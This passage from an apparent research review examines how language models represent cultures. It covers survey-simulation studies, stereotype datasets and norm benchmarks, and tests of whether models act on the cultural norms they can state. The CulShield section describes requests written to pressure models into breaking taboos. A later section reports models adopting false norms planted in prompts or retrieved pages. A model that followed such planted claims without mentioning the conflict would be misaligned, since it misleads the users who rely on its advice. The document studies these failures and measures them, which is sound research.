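Training that rewards correct guesses causes models to lose the variation within a country. Suppose that 60 per cent of Nigerians of a certain age and background answer "very important" to a question and 40 per cent answer "fairly important". A model guessing one person's answer will be right most often if it always guesses "very important", so training pushes it toward giving that answer for all of them.

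Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of real survey respondents from 12 countries and had them predict each person's answers. After fine-tuning on the survey, the most accurate model got 57.9 per cent right, up from 49.7. But the standard deviation of its answers fell from 64 per cent of that of people's answers to half. For Nigeria, its answers had 11 per cent of the spread of people's answers, compared with 70 to 87 per cent for rich Western democracies. Always choosing each country's most common answer would have been right 63.2 per cent of the time, but would have produced no spread within each country.

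Most of the loss of variety came from general training in following instructions, not from training on the survey. A version of the model trained only to predict text gave answers with 1.22 times the spread of people's. Instruction training reduced this to 0.59 times, before the model had seen any survey data. Survey training narrowed the spread further, but it brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the human one. Making the model choose its words more randomly did not restore the missing variety.

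Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a similar loss of diversity between countries. They fine-tuned six models on answers from 14 countries and asked them to respond as people from those countries would. They measured diversity by comparing the answers a model gave for different countries, on a scale where 0 means the answers were always the same. Real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterwards, although their answers had moved closer to people's on average. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately chosen varied answers for the training data, so a lack of variety in the examples does not explain the result.

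The respondents had described only themselves, and nobody had asked them what Nigerians in general are like. Training still produced a model that treats Nigerians as nearly interchangeable, which is stereotyping in the social sense. Better data alone would therefore not meet Zhou and colleagues' objection if developers kept rewarding the single most likely answer.

### Tracing answers to pretraining text

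Most of what a model can say about a culture comes from unstructured pretraining text. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets. The model labelled 65 per cent of the web pages sampled from a pretraining collection as having cultural content, but only 12 per cent of an instruction-training dataset and less than 1 per cent of a reasoning dataset. Most of this content was facts about cultures or mentions of things like foods and holidays. Less of it covered preferences or how people deal with one another. The figures are rough because human annotators often disagreed about which labels applied.

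In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) looked for the pretraining text behind particular answers. They asked OLMo-7B, whose pretraining text is public, to complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They collected 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing for each of 110 cultures.

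For each food or garment, the researchers searched the pretraining text for documents that mentioned it together with a given culture and were mainly about that culture. They then calculated what share of all the documents mentioning the item met these criteria. If Japan's share for miso soup, for instance, was far higher than other cultures' shares, they classified miso soup as something the model had memorised for Japan.

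By this test, the model had memorised 46 per cent of the different foods it named and 26 per cent of the garments, but memorised items made up only about 4 per cent of its food responses and less than 1 per cent of its clothing responses. Most responses were items it suggested for at least half of the cultures, such as chicken, rice, jeans and T-shirts. It also attributed items from one culture to another, such as kimonos to Koreans. It was most likely to attribute other cultures' dishes to cultures that rarely appeared in the pretraining text.

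The model's responses were usually bland, but this varied widely between nationalities. Memorised foods made up 42 per cent of the responses about Mexicans and none of those about Trinidadians. Bland responses show poor cultural competence, but they are also not what one would expect from a model that had mainly absorbed vivid stereotypes.

Li and colleagues also asked people born in eight of the countries which items were emblematic of their culture. The answers largely agreed with the list of memorised items, more closely for clothing than for food. Exceptions included business suits for Japan, which are common there but not a national emblem. The agreement fits the idea that people tend to name a nationality when they write about something typical of it.

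But the method does not distinguish text by people describing a culture from text by people taking part in it. A Japanese cook's recipe for miso soup and a tourist's remark that the Japanese eat it every day would both count as evidence for the link between miso soup and Japan. The results show that the model's associations depend on how often words occur together, but not which kind of text it learned them from. Li and colleagues also studied only one fairly small model, and they did not retrain it without the relevant documents, which would have been a stronger test of where the associations came from.

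### Direct evidence of absorbed stereotypes

The most direct test comes from an earlier project that set out to collect stereotypes. To build *StereoKG*, Deshpande, Ruiter and colleagues (2022) searched Twitter and Reddit for phrases such as "Why are Germans" and "Americans are so", covering five nationalities and five religious groups (counting atheists as one). They turned the questions into statements, so "Why are Germans punctual?" would become "Germans are punctual". The resulting collection has 4,722 entries.

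StereoKG and CultureBank were built in similar ways. Both teams searched for remarks about groups, then used one program to put the remarks into a fixed form and another to merge similar ones. Shi and colleagues present CultureBank as cultural knowledge that may contain some stereotypes, and criticise StereoKG as noisy because it wasn't properly filtered. Deshpande and colleagues, who built StereoKG, thought the boundary between cultural knowledge and stereotypes was too unclear to draw and treated the two terms as interchangeable. Other teams have tried to avoid the problem by using more formal sources. Shi and colleagues mention one that started from Wikipedia and followed its links to other pages, but they argue that such sources miss much of everyday life and present customs as if everyone followed them.

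Three students, from Germany, India and Iran, rated how much they believed each of 100 StereoKG entries on a scale from 0 to 4. The average rating was 1.36. Entries that several people had posted averaged 1.56, compared with 1.17 for those from a single post, so repetition was a weak sign of credibility.

Deshpande and colleagues then trained two versions of RoBERTa, an older language model that fills in missing words, on the posts behind the entries. They tested both versions on 100 statements from the collection with a word hidden in each, as in "Americans don't have free [healthcare]". Before this training, the hidden word was among each version's first five guesses 37 per cent of the time. Afterwards, it was among them 48 per cent of the time for one version and 49 per cent for the other.

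This shows that a model can learn stereotypes from a few thousand mined posts. The result is partly expected, because the test statements came from the same collection as the training posts, and training on a text generally makes a model better at completing it. Filling in a blank also doesn't show that the model would apply the stereotype to a person. The one practical test, recognising hate speech, was inconclusive because only 9 examples in one test set and 33 in the other involved a relevant stereotype.

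The evidence from CultureBank is indirect. The comments came from people reacting to culture shock, nobody checked whether the records were true, and training made models somewhat more likely to convey what such records contain. The models therefore probably also learned some of the commenters' mistakes and exaggerations, but Shi and colleagues did not test for this. The survey studies are evidence that models lose variation during training, which would be a problem even for models that were never trained on comments about foreign countries.

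Some results suggest that training on cultural material need not increase stereotyping. Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the culturally relevant 15 per cent of a general training dataset. Its score on BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes, was 67.0 both before and after. In one BBQ question, two women whose names suggest different ethnic backgrounds arrive at a courthouse, and the model is asked which of them abstains from drugs, although nothing in the text reveals it. But the training data was general material with some cultural content rather than a collection of remarks about groups, so the result is weak evidence about data like CultureBank.

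In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), Tonga, Liu and colleagues extracted statements about everyday life in five countries from an OpenAI model. Two native speakers examined 30 of them, about weddings and death in four of the countries, and judged most free of stereotypes and unfair generalisations. Adding similar statements to the prompts of smaller models often improved their answers to questions about Arab and Indonesian culture. The sample is far too small to be conclusive, and the team warns that extracted material can reproduce stereotypes, a warning repeated in *AI models are becoming cultural archives* (2026), an account by MBZUAI, where some of the team work. But the findings suggest that a model can hold descriptions of a culture that people who know it accept.

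A better test would use habits for which researchers know both what people say they do and what they actually do. One example is how the Vietnamese students in Australia answered compliments on paper and in person. Researchers could train one copy of a model on statements about such habits and another on recorded conversations, then compare both with what people did. If the copy trained on statements moved toward them even where they were wrong, that would show the kind of learning Zhou and colleagues describe.

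## How models' picture of societies compares with surveys

Until someone runs such an experiment, surveys offer a rougher test. Researchers can ask a model how people in a particular society would answer a question, then compare its estimate with their actual answers. This method can show where a model's errors are but not which text caused them, because companies keep most of the training text of their leading models secret. If models learn about societies mainly from remarks, they should do best on conduct that people often remark on, and they should probably exaggerate the differences between societies. Recent results fit the first expectation better than the second.

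### Everyday norms in the United States

Models estimate everyday American norms better than most Americans do. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings of 555 scenarios by 555 people in the United States. Each scenario paired a behavior with a situation, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Each participant rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating of every scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, closer than any participant's ratings. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than at least 96 per cent of participants.

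The comparison was uneven because the participants gave their own opinions, while the models tried to predict the average. Someone who thinks singing on a bus is fine will differ from the average without misjudging what others think. A 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this problem by asking 320 people to estimate the population's average too. The six models it tested were still clearly more accurate than the average person. People made larger errors, but their errors differed, so averaging their estimates greatly improved accuracy. The models tended to make the same errors, so averaging several models helped little.

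Reading in church is one of the shared errors. Participants rated it 6.4 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, and Claude's and Gemini's estimates were also too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants were thinking of hymns and scripture, while the models' estimates reflect solitary reading. All the models also rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did. This could be reporting bias, if stories show couples kissing in cinemas far more often than they show other viewers being annoyed by it. Nobody has tested either explanation.

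### Differences between 90 societies

A model can estimate what Americans approve of without being able to estimate how Turks differ from Germans. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They gave four models the name of a society and a scenario from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, and asked for the average rating that people there would give. In that survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, which combine 15 behaviors with 10 situations, on a scale from -2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate) (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*).

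Suppose people in one society rate kissing in a public park at -1.5 and people in another rate it at 0.5. A model can make the gap between them too small, or it can put the two societies in the wrong order. To measure the first error, the researchers divided the spread of the model's estimates for a scenario across societies by the spread of the survey averages. A ratio of 1 means the model spread the societies as far apart as the survey did. To measure the second error, they correlated the estimates with the survey averages across societies. The table shows both measures, averaged over the scenarios. The last column shows how well the estimates for a single society matched its ratings across the 150 scenarios.

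| Model | Spread between societies, relative to the survey | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 | .86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 | .83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 | .83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 | .87 |

The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half, and their estimates only weakly predicted which societies are more accepting of a given behavior. Correcting for random error in the survey and in the models' answers raises the correlations across societies only to between .26 and .40.

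A model could score well in the last column, where the results look far better, without any information about particular societies. People in most places probably find it more acceptable to laugh at a party than at a funeral, so a single list of ratings used for all 90 societies would correlate well with each society's own list. The models' advantage over individual people was also smaller outside the United States. Depending on the model, 46 to 82 per cent of respondents in the average society were further from their society's average than the model was. In each model's worst society, only 2 to 17 per cent were.

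The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and in the average society 70 per cent of respondents were students. Eriksson and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5 about university students and compared its estimates with the students' ratings alone. The correlation across societies was .30, compared with .28 for the ordinary prompt. The samples' answers about values such as belief in God also agree well with those in representative surveys. A different mix of respondents might change the results somewhat, but it probably wouldn't make such weak correlations strong.

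The models might also have information that an English prompt does not bring out. For 16 societies, the researchers repeated part of the test in the language of the local survey. The correlations across societies rose by .04 to .12, and the spread increased in all four models but stayed below the survey's. In a further test with four countries, the additional spread matched real differences better in only two of the four models. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire and gave different ratings, but no model reproduced the difference in either English or Arabic.

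When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth came closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. An earlier paper, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), reported a similar tendency for broad values. The default answers of five models were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and naming another country reproduced some real differences. In the everyday-norms study, however, the default ratings were not especially close to Americans' survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 societies. Comparing a model only with its own estimates may therefore overstate how American its default ratings are.

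### Why kissing is easier than reading a newspaper

The models' accuracy depended heavily on the behavior. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies was .62 for kissing on the mouth, .58 for flirting and .42 for cursing. It was .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The other three models ranked the 15 behaviors in nearly the same order.

The models tended to do better on behaviors that people consider vulgar. The survey asked what someone who disapproved of a behavior would see as the main problem with it, and the more often respondents chose vulgarity, rather than lack of consideration or lack of sense, the better the models did. This held after the researchers allowed for how much societies differ on each scenario, since larger differences are easier to detect. They first found the pattern in GPT-5, then publicly recorded their prediction before testing three other models,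 and it held for all three.

As a possible explanation, Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people discuss cultural differences about vulgar conduct more explicitly, so the training text contains more about them. That would fit Zhou and colleagues' argument well. Travellers warn one another about kissing in public, and newspapers report on couples in trouble for it, but hardly anyone compares countries by whether people may read a newspaper in a restaurant. A model that depended on such comments would have little information about reading in restaurants.

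But nobody measured how much people write about each behavior, in the models' training text or anywhere else. Eriksson and colleagues also mention a link with concerns about purity, which suggests another explanation for the result. The Global Study of Everyday Norms found that societies that put more weight on values such as purity are less permissive about vulgar behavior. A model could therefore estimate attitudes to kissing from a country's reputation for being religious or traditional, without having read anything about kissing there. That reputation offers no obvious way to estimate attitudes to newspapers. With only 15 behaviors, many other differences between kissing and newspapers could also matter.

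Researchers could test the explanation based on comments directly, using models whose training text is public. They could count how often documents mention each behavior together with a society, then check whether those counts predict the models' accuracy better than vulgarity does. If they did, the explanation would be much stronger.

The researchers also tested how well the models estimated change over time. An earlier survey, conducted between 2000 and 2003, had covered 120 of the scenarios in 26 of the societies. The researchers had the models estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, then compared the implied changes with the measured ones. GPT-5's estimates correlated .24 with the measured changes, but the correlation fell to -.08 without the ten scenarios about listening to music on headphones, a habit whose growing acceptability researchers had already documented.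 Claude's correlation also fell to about zero without those scenarios, while GPT-5.4's was about zero even with them included. Only Gemini's stayed clearly positive, at .35. Three of the models thus captured little or no change beyond the best-known one, though differences between the two surveys' samples may account for part of the mismatch.

### Understated and overstated differences

*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) adapts psychologists' "kernel of truth" account of stereotypes to test what models assume about political groups. On this account, beliefs about groups exaggerate real differences because people judge a group by the traits that best distinguish it from another group, even if those traits are rare. Suppose 10 per cent of one party's voters hold an unusual view, compared with 2 per cent of the other's. The view is five times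 as common in the first party, so people think of it as typical of that party, although 90 per cent of its voters don't hold it.

In the everyday-norms results, all four models made societies look too similar, which is not what a simple account of this kind predicts. This was not just a preference for moderate numbers, because within a society the models' ratings varied more across scenarios than the survey ratings did. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack information about particular societies or the prompts fail to draw it out.

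If a model had no information distinguishing newspaper readers in Vietnam from those in Poland, it would give both countries much the same rating. Such a lack of information would be compatible with Zhou and colleagues' claim that comments leave out whatever nobody remarks on. Training could also make the ratings similar. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on survey answers, the models' answers for different countries became more alike, and commercial training probably sometimes has a similar effect.

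The figures also show that a model can understate differences between societies overall and still overstate the ones it reports. Dividing a model's correlation with the survey across societies by its relative spread gives a rough idea of how much of a reported difference is real, and for these four models the result is between 0.5 and 0.7. When a model puts two societies one point apart, the survey would on average put them only 0.5 to 0.7 points apart, because many of the differences the model reports are between the wrong societies. Someone who asks a model for a country's norms may therefore learn too little about how that country differs from others, and the differences the model does mention may be too large.

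### Film plots and stereotypes

*Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer examples of exaggeration. The study used Wikipedia plot summaries of 80 films, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States. People who had lived in each country read the summaries of its films and wrote rules that the stories brought to mind, such as "It is immoral to carry on an affair while being married". OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote rules for the same plots. Other people from the four countries, who wrote none themselves, then rated the rules.

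The raters found the model's rules about as accurate as the human ones, except for China, where the human rules scored 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale. The model's rules were less specific to the culture, which may be partly why they were accurate. For example, a rule against betraying one's friends is hard to dispute anywhere. The model's rules were also less stereotypical than the rules people wrote about their own countries. Raters tended to find rules more stereotypical when they found them more specific to a culture (a correlation of .46). A model that avoids stereotypes by staying general will therefore leave out some of what makes a culture distinctive.

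Liu and colleagues then reversed the task and prompted the model to rate rules as someone from a given country would. Chinese raters moderately agreed with the rule "It is bad to work all of the time". When the model was prompted to answer as a Chinese person, its most common answer was to disagree, but with no country in the prompt, its answer was to strongly agree. It also predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree that young bachelors are not encouraged to live alone, but the Iranian raters were divided. Its prediction for India matched the Indian raters' answers on a rule praising marriage within one's own religion, but those raters considered the rule highly stereotypical.

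These cases suggest how a model could make societies too similar in general and still caricature them on particular subjects. Chinese overwork is a familiar topic in English-language media, so a model can learn the stereotype from plenty of text. But Liu and colleagues picked the examples to illustrate the problem, from rules that people had already judged stereotypical, and added the one about overwork by hand. The examples show that exaggeration happens, but they don't show how common it is. Most of the raters also lived in English-speaking countries, and films tend to be about unusual events.

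The study also found that the model's default ratings were closest to those it gave when answering as an American. On a measure where 0 means identical answers, the distance was 0.12 for the United States, 0.20 for Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China. Like the default test in the everyday-norms study, this compares the model only with itself, so it doesn't show how close the default ratings are to the views of real Americans.

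### What the name of a country adds

Researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents often describe each imaginary person in detail, hoping the model will combine the details into a plausible opinion. Wang tested which details matter, using 42 questions from the European Social Survey, which asks random samples of people the same questions in many countries. The test covered 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries. A model received a short profile of each respondent and answered in the role of that person.

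When the profile gave only gender, age and year of birth, the models' simulated country averages had almost no correlation with the real ones (median -.03). Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to .52, and the name alone did just as well. Fuller profiles, with up to 20 facts including education, occupation and politics, brought no consistent improvement, and some facts, such as household income, lowered the correlation.

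Naming a country raised the correlation only when the country was correct. On questions with an ordinary answer scale, the median correlation was .56 for a full profile with the correct country, .40 with no country and .34 with a wrong one. The correlation without a country was well above zero because the other facts in a full profile give some clues to where a person lives.

Within a country, the simulated answers barely predicted who held which opinion. The median correlation between a respondent's answer and the simulated one was never above .028, while a simple statistical model based on five facts about each person reached .210. Nearly all the variation among simulated people in one country was random and changed when Wang ran the same prompts again. The language model was in effect giving one answer for the country and adding noise, so someone could learn almost nothing from it about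 how an unemployed Portuguese woman's views differ from those of a Portuguese manager.

The models also ranked countries backwards on 11 questions, most severely on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish (-.82). Most of this error came from the answer scale, not from a mistaken picture of European attitudes. The prompt gave a range such as 1 to 5 without saying what the numbers meant, and on ten of the 11 questions a low number meant agreement. When Wang labeled the ends of the scale in words, naming the country improved the ranking on eight of the ten such questions in the main comparison. Researchers who omit these labels may mistake a misread scale for a lack of cultural knowledge.

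Wang suggests that the models recover what people publicly say about a country rather than what its residents say about themselves. The models' answers correlated with survey results at about .80 for trust in the police, parliament and the courts, which journalists and academics often compare between countries. On questions about people's own health, income and safety after dark, the models ranked countries backwards. This interpretation would support Zhou and colleagues, but Wang formed it after seeing the results, and the personal questions that went wrong also had reversed scales, which might explain the errors. Wang acknowledges that no part of the experiment can separate accurate knowledge of a country from a stereotype about it.

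The models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, were small, so larger ones may well do better. They were also compared with a demanding baseline, the average of a country's neighbors in the same survey. This average ranked countries about as well as the best prompts did and was much closer to the actual values, with a typical error of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for the model. A researcher who already has data from Spain and Italy would do better to estimate Portugal's answers from that data than to ask either of these models.

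### Imitations by outsiders

If comments about a group come largely from outsiders, a model asked to speak as a member might sound like an outsider pretending to be one. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested this with 3,200 participants and 16 identities in the United States, based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves. Others answered as they imagined a member of another group would, for example a sighted person writing as someone with impaired vision. The researchers prompted four models to take on the same identities, collected 100 answers from each, and checked whether those answers were closer to the members' answers or to the imitations.

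One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Using six measures of similarity and four models, the researchers made 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people, the only three identities for which the pattern held across the models. On political questions, the pattern appeared for non-binary people, people with impaired vision, women and Generation Z, but much less for White people. It didn't appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, where the identity in the prompt made little difference.

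Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 produced an answer that began with regret at not being able to fully see pictures of crowds at the border. A sighted person pretending to be blind might well start this way, but a blind person has little reason to mention blindness when asked about immigration.

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation similar to Zhou and colleagues' argument. Online text seldom states its author's identity, so passages containing a phrase such as "a blind person" are often written about blind people rather than by them. White Americans, for instance, rarely mention being White, while others may have reason to bring it up. Similarly, Pittsburgh's name was attached to impressions of "Yinzers" but not to Esther R.'s own speech.

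They also tried replacing the group label in the prompt with a name common in that group, such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man". Authors often sign their writing, so a name should lead to text by members of the group more often than the label would. The answers for Black men and women generally moved closer to what members had written, though not all the way, and with exceptions such as Black men in Llama 2. Names made less difference for White men and women. This test is better evidence for the explanation than the original comparison because it changes the supposed cause and observes the effect. The evidence is still indirect because nobody examined who wrote the models' training text.

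The models' answers also varied less than people's for nearly every identity and measure. The researchers sorted answers into five categories, for example by how hard a person's life sounded, and 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically fell into only about three. Models writing as non-binary people kept mentioning that others ignored their pronouns. Non-binary participants gave more varied accounts, including one who was happy with either "he" or "they". Making GPT-4's word choice more random turned its answers into gibberish before the opinions in them became as varied as people's.

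The researchers ran these models in the summer of 2023, and two of the four were small even then. They argue that newer models will have the same problems as long as developers train them on unattributed text and reward the most likely wording, but the study can't show that this has happened. The study also covered only identities within one country. An American model prompted to speak as a Vietnamese person may have the same difficulty, perhaps more so if most of the English text about Vietnam is by foreigners, but that would have to be tested separately.

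### Survey answers are statements too

All these studies compare a model with what people said, and none measures what people did. Respondents to the Global Study of Everyday Norms rated how appropriate it is to kiss in a park, but researchers did not observe how often people do so. The European Social Survey includes questions about conduct, such as whether people voted and how often they attend religious services, but the answers are self-reported. A model that matched every survey average could still be wrong about behavior wherever the respondents were wrong about it, as the Vietnamese students in Australia were when they wrote "thank you" on the questionnaire.

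Surveys are still a better guide than mined comments to what a society approves of, because they don't depend on who chooses to comment. But it is less certain what the answers represent. Strimling and colleagues argue that people rating appropriateness are estimating the shared standard more than expressing a personal preference. If so, the everyday-norms study compares models largely with perceived norms, which can be mistaken.

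A survey on climate change asked people both what they would do themselves and what they thought others would do. Worldwide, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, but people thought only 43 per cent of others would. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) asked four models to estimate this perceived share for 125 countries. Given only a country's name, the models were off by 7.6 to 13 percentage points on average.

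When the prompt added the share of people in the country who were willing to give, the errors of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Maverick fell to about 5 points. The errors of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash grew to about 14 and 15 points, because their estimates stayed too close to that share and didn't allow enough for people's pessimism about one another. In a version of the prompt with more facts about each country, swapping the countries' names hardly changed the errors, so the models relied mostly on the numbers in the prompt. The two more accurate models did about as well as an ordinary statistical formula.

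A chatbot that tells a user how much support climate action has needs to distinguish what people want from what they think others want. It would need a third figure to describe how people behave, because the survey recorded what respondents said they would give but not whether they gave it.

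## Stating a norm and acting on it

Surveys can test whether a model can state what people in a society think, but not whether it uses that knowledge when a user asks for something else. In China, for example, a green hat on a man implies that his wife is unfaithful. A chatbot may correctly say not to give a Chinese man a green hat, yet suggest some when a user asks for help choosing a stylish one for a Chinese friend. Researchers call this a knowledge-behavior gap, meaning the difference between how often a model can state a norm and how often its own responses respect it.

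### Knowing that and knowing how

In the 1940s, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a similar distinction between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. A boy who can recite the rules of chess but can't make the right moves doesn't know how to play, and another boy may know how to play without being able to state a single rule.

Ryle argued against the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule and then applying it. Consulting a rule well also takes intelligence, since people can pick a rule that has no bearing on the situation. If every intelligent act required consulting a rule first, that consultation would require another, and nobody could ever begin. Some philosophers reject Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to ride a bicycle is a matter of knowing that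 a certain way of moving is a way to ride one.

The distinction fits language models only loosely. A chess player states a rule by speaking and follows it by moving a piece, but a model does both by producing text. Its conduct consists of things like the advice it gives and the stories it writes. Researchers can still check whether a model respects a norm when nobody has mentioned it. Ryle's point about picking the right rule also applies to any system trained on a list of norms, because the list doesn't indicate which norm matters in a particular conversation.

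### Taboos hidden in requests

*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* introduces CulShield, a test based on 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. Some of its prompts are direct questions about a taboo, such as whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat. Others conceal the taboo in a request, such as asking for help choosing the hat. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the requests and judged whether the answers violated the taboos.

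In English, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 71 per cent of the direct questions correctly, but when a request contained a hidden taboo, it violated that taboo 87 per cent of the time. Every model's violation rate was at least 63 per cent in all three languages tested. Recognising a taboo seemed to make little difference. GPT-4o-mini recognised 95 per cent of the taboos in English but violated 71 per cent of those, compared with 73 per cent of the few it had not recognised.

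These violation rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would get a bad answer. The team instructed GPT-4o to write requests that would pressure a model into ignoring the taboo, and told human reviewers to delete any that failed to produce a violation. Some of the requests are also harmless. One example in the instructions, based on Spain's ban on smoking in public places, is a request for a short story in which two characters bond over a cigarette in a busy Spanish café, a scene a novelist could write without offending anyone in Spain.

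The judging was also strict, because GPT-4o had to count an answer as a violation if it avoided the harmful part of the request but did not point out the taboo. That is reasonable for the green hat, since the user needs the warning, but the 87 per cent therefore includes omissions as well as offensive advice.

*CultureForest* (2026), a test covering 53 countries and regions, used everyday scenarios instead of traps and allowed for neutral answers, which neither follow nor break a norm. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, took both tests. Its violation rate was 82 per cent on CulShield's English requests. On CultureForest's open questions, it violated strict norms about 0.5 per cent of the time, followed them 49 per cent of the time and was otherwise neutral. Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed strict norms 66 to 70 per cent of the time and also violated them only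 about 0.5 per cent of the time. These figures come from a small model trained to judge the answers, but its errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference between the two tests. On this evidence, models seldom give openly offensive advice in ordinary situations, and more often fail by leaving out the relevant norm.

CulShield's taboos are also largely metapragmatic discourse. The team found them through Google searches, on sites including Rough Guides, Bored Panda and tour company pages. They kept a taboo if it came from an authoritative source, such as a government publication, or if they found at least two similar statements. Three experts then checked the taboos they had kept. Two travel blogs that had copied the same claim would have met the second condition, so the experts would have had to catch any mistake.

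Models violated taboos more often when the culture was close to that of the language in the question. For GPT-4o-mini in English, the correlation between violations and cultural distance was -.47. The team concludes that models are more cautious about distant cultures. A possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that models learned about taboos mainly from writers explaining foreign customs to their compatriots, who rarely need a warning about customs at home.

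### Choosing an answer and giving advice

In *The Culture Within* (2026), Arif, Danisman and colleagues tested whether models advise the behavior they can pick out from a list. Their test, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. According to the Cultural Atlas, a website of country profiles, Indonesians do not open gifts immediately. A model either chose between opening the present and setting it aside, or gave advice in its own words. Two other models judged whether the advice matched the documented norm.

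The table shows the results as percentages. In the first three columns of figures, the prompt named only the country. In the last column, it also stated a false norm, for example that Indonesians open gifts immediately.

| Model | Chose the documented behavior | Chose it, corrected for guessing | Advised it | Advised it despite a false norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 51 | 58 | 18 |
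| Gemma-3-12B | 84 | 67 | 63 | 16 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 87 | 75 | 75 | 43 |

Arif and colleagues conclude that models choose the documented behavior far more often than they advise it. But random guessing between two options is right half the time. The corrected column removes the correct answers expected from guessing, on the assumption that models guess at random when they lack the answer. Most of the gap then disappears, and Llama's rate of advising the documented behavior is higher than its corrected rate of choosing it. The correction is rough, because models don't guess at random. Even with no country in the prompt, they chose the documented behavior 70 to 78 per cent of the time. Still, the difference between choosing and advising may come more from the question format than from a failure to act on knowledge.

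On CultureForest, the leading models scored above 90 per cent when they chose the best of four options. When they had to judge each option separately, and scored only if they got all four right, GPT-5.2 fell to 53 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 51 per cent. The models were still only assessing behavior that someone else had described, so the drop can't be due to a difference between knowing a norm and acting on it.

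### When the prompt states a false norm

The last column of the table is better evidence that a model can have knowledge and not use it. Adding a false norm lowered the share of advice that matched the documented norm by 32 to 47 percentage points. Among scenarios where a model had given the right advice from the country alone, Llama still gave it after the false norm was added in 26 per cent, Gemma in 24 per cent and Qwen in 52 per cent.

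To find out whether the correct information was still available, the researchers intervened inside two models, Llama and Gemma, to block them from drawing on the words of the false norm as they produced an answer. In samples of scenarios that each model had answered correctly when given only the country, this raised the share of correct advice from 26 to 89 per cent for Llama and from 18 to 86 per cent for Gemma. It helped much less in scenarios the models had originally got wrong. The models had therefore kept the right information but did not use it once the prompt contradicted it.

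A false norm's effect on the models depended on where it appeared to come from. The table gives the percentage of answers that still matched the documented norm.

| How the prompt presented the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to a guide to local customs | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Stated without a source | 18 | 15 | 48 |
| Attributed to hearsay | 31 | 45 | 86 |
| Followed by the user's doubt | 43 | 60 | 91 |

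It can be reasonable to accept a stated norm. A user who writes that people in her part of Indonesia open gifts at once may be right, and a profile of the whole country can't show that she is wrong. Many people would also trust a guidebook over a vague memory. The models' mistake was to follow the false norm without mentioning the conflict. More than 80 per cent of the answers that did not match the documented norm followed the false one without reservation. Naming the country made Llama and Gemma more likely to accept the false norm and made no difference to Qwen.

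This matters for chatbots that search online before answering, because a retrieved page enters the prompt with an apparent source. A popular mistake about Japan on that page could then override better information the model learned from other text. Zhou and colleagues' concern about data mined from comments therefore also applies to descriptions that a model retrieves only when a user asks a question.

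### The wrong units for the right country

CulShield, CultureLens and CultureForest all take their norms from written descriptions, so they test whether a model's advice agrees with what someone wrote about a country, not with what people there do. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) mostly avoids this problem by testing units of measurement, since we don't need a survey or travel blog to establish that people in France use degrees Celsius.

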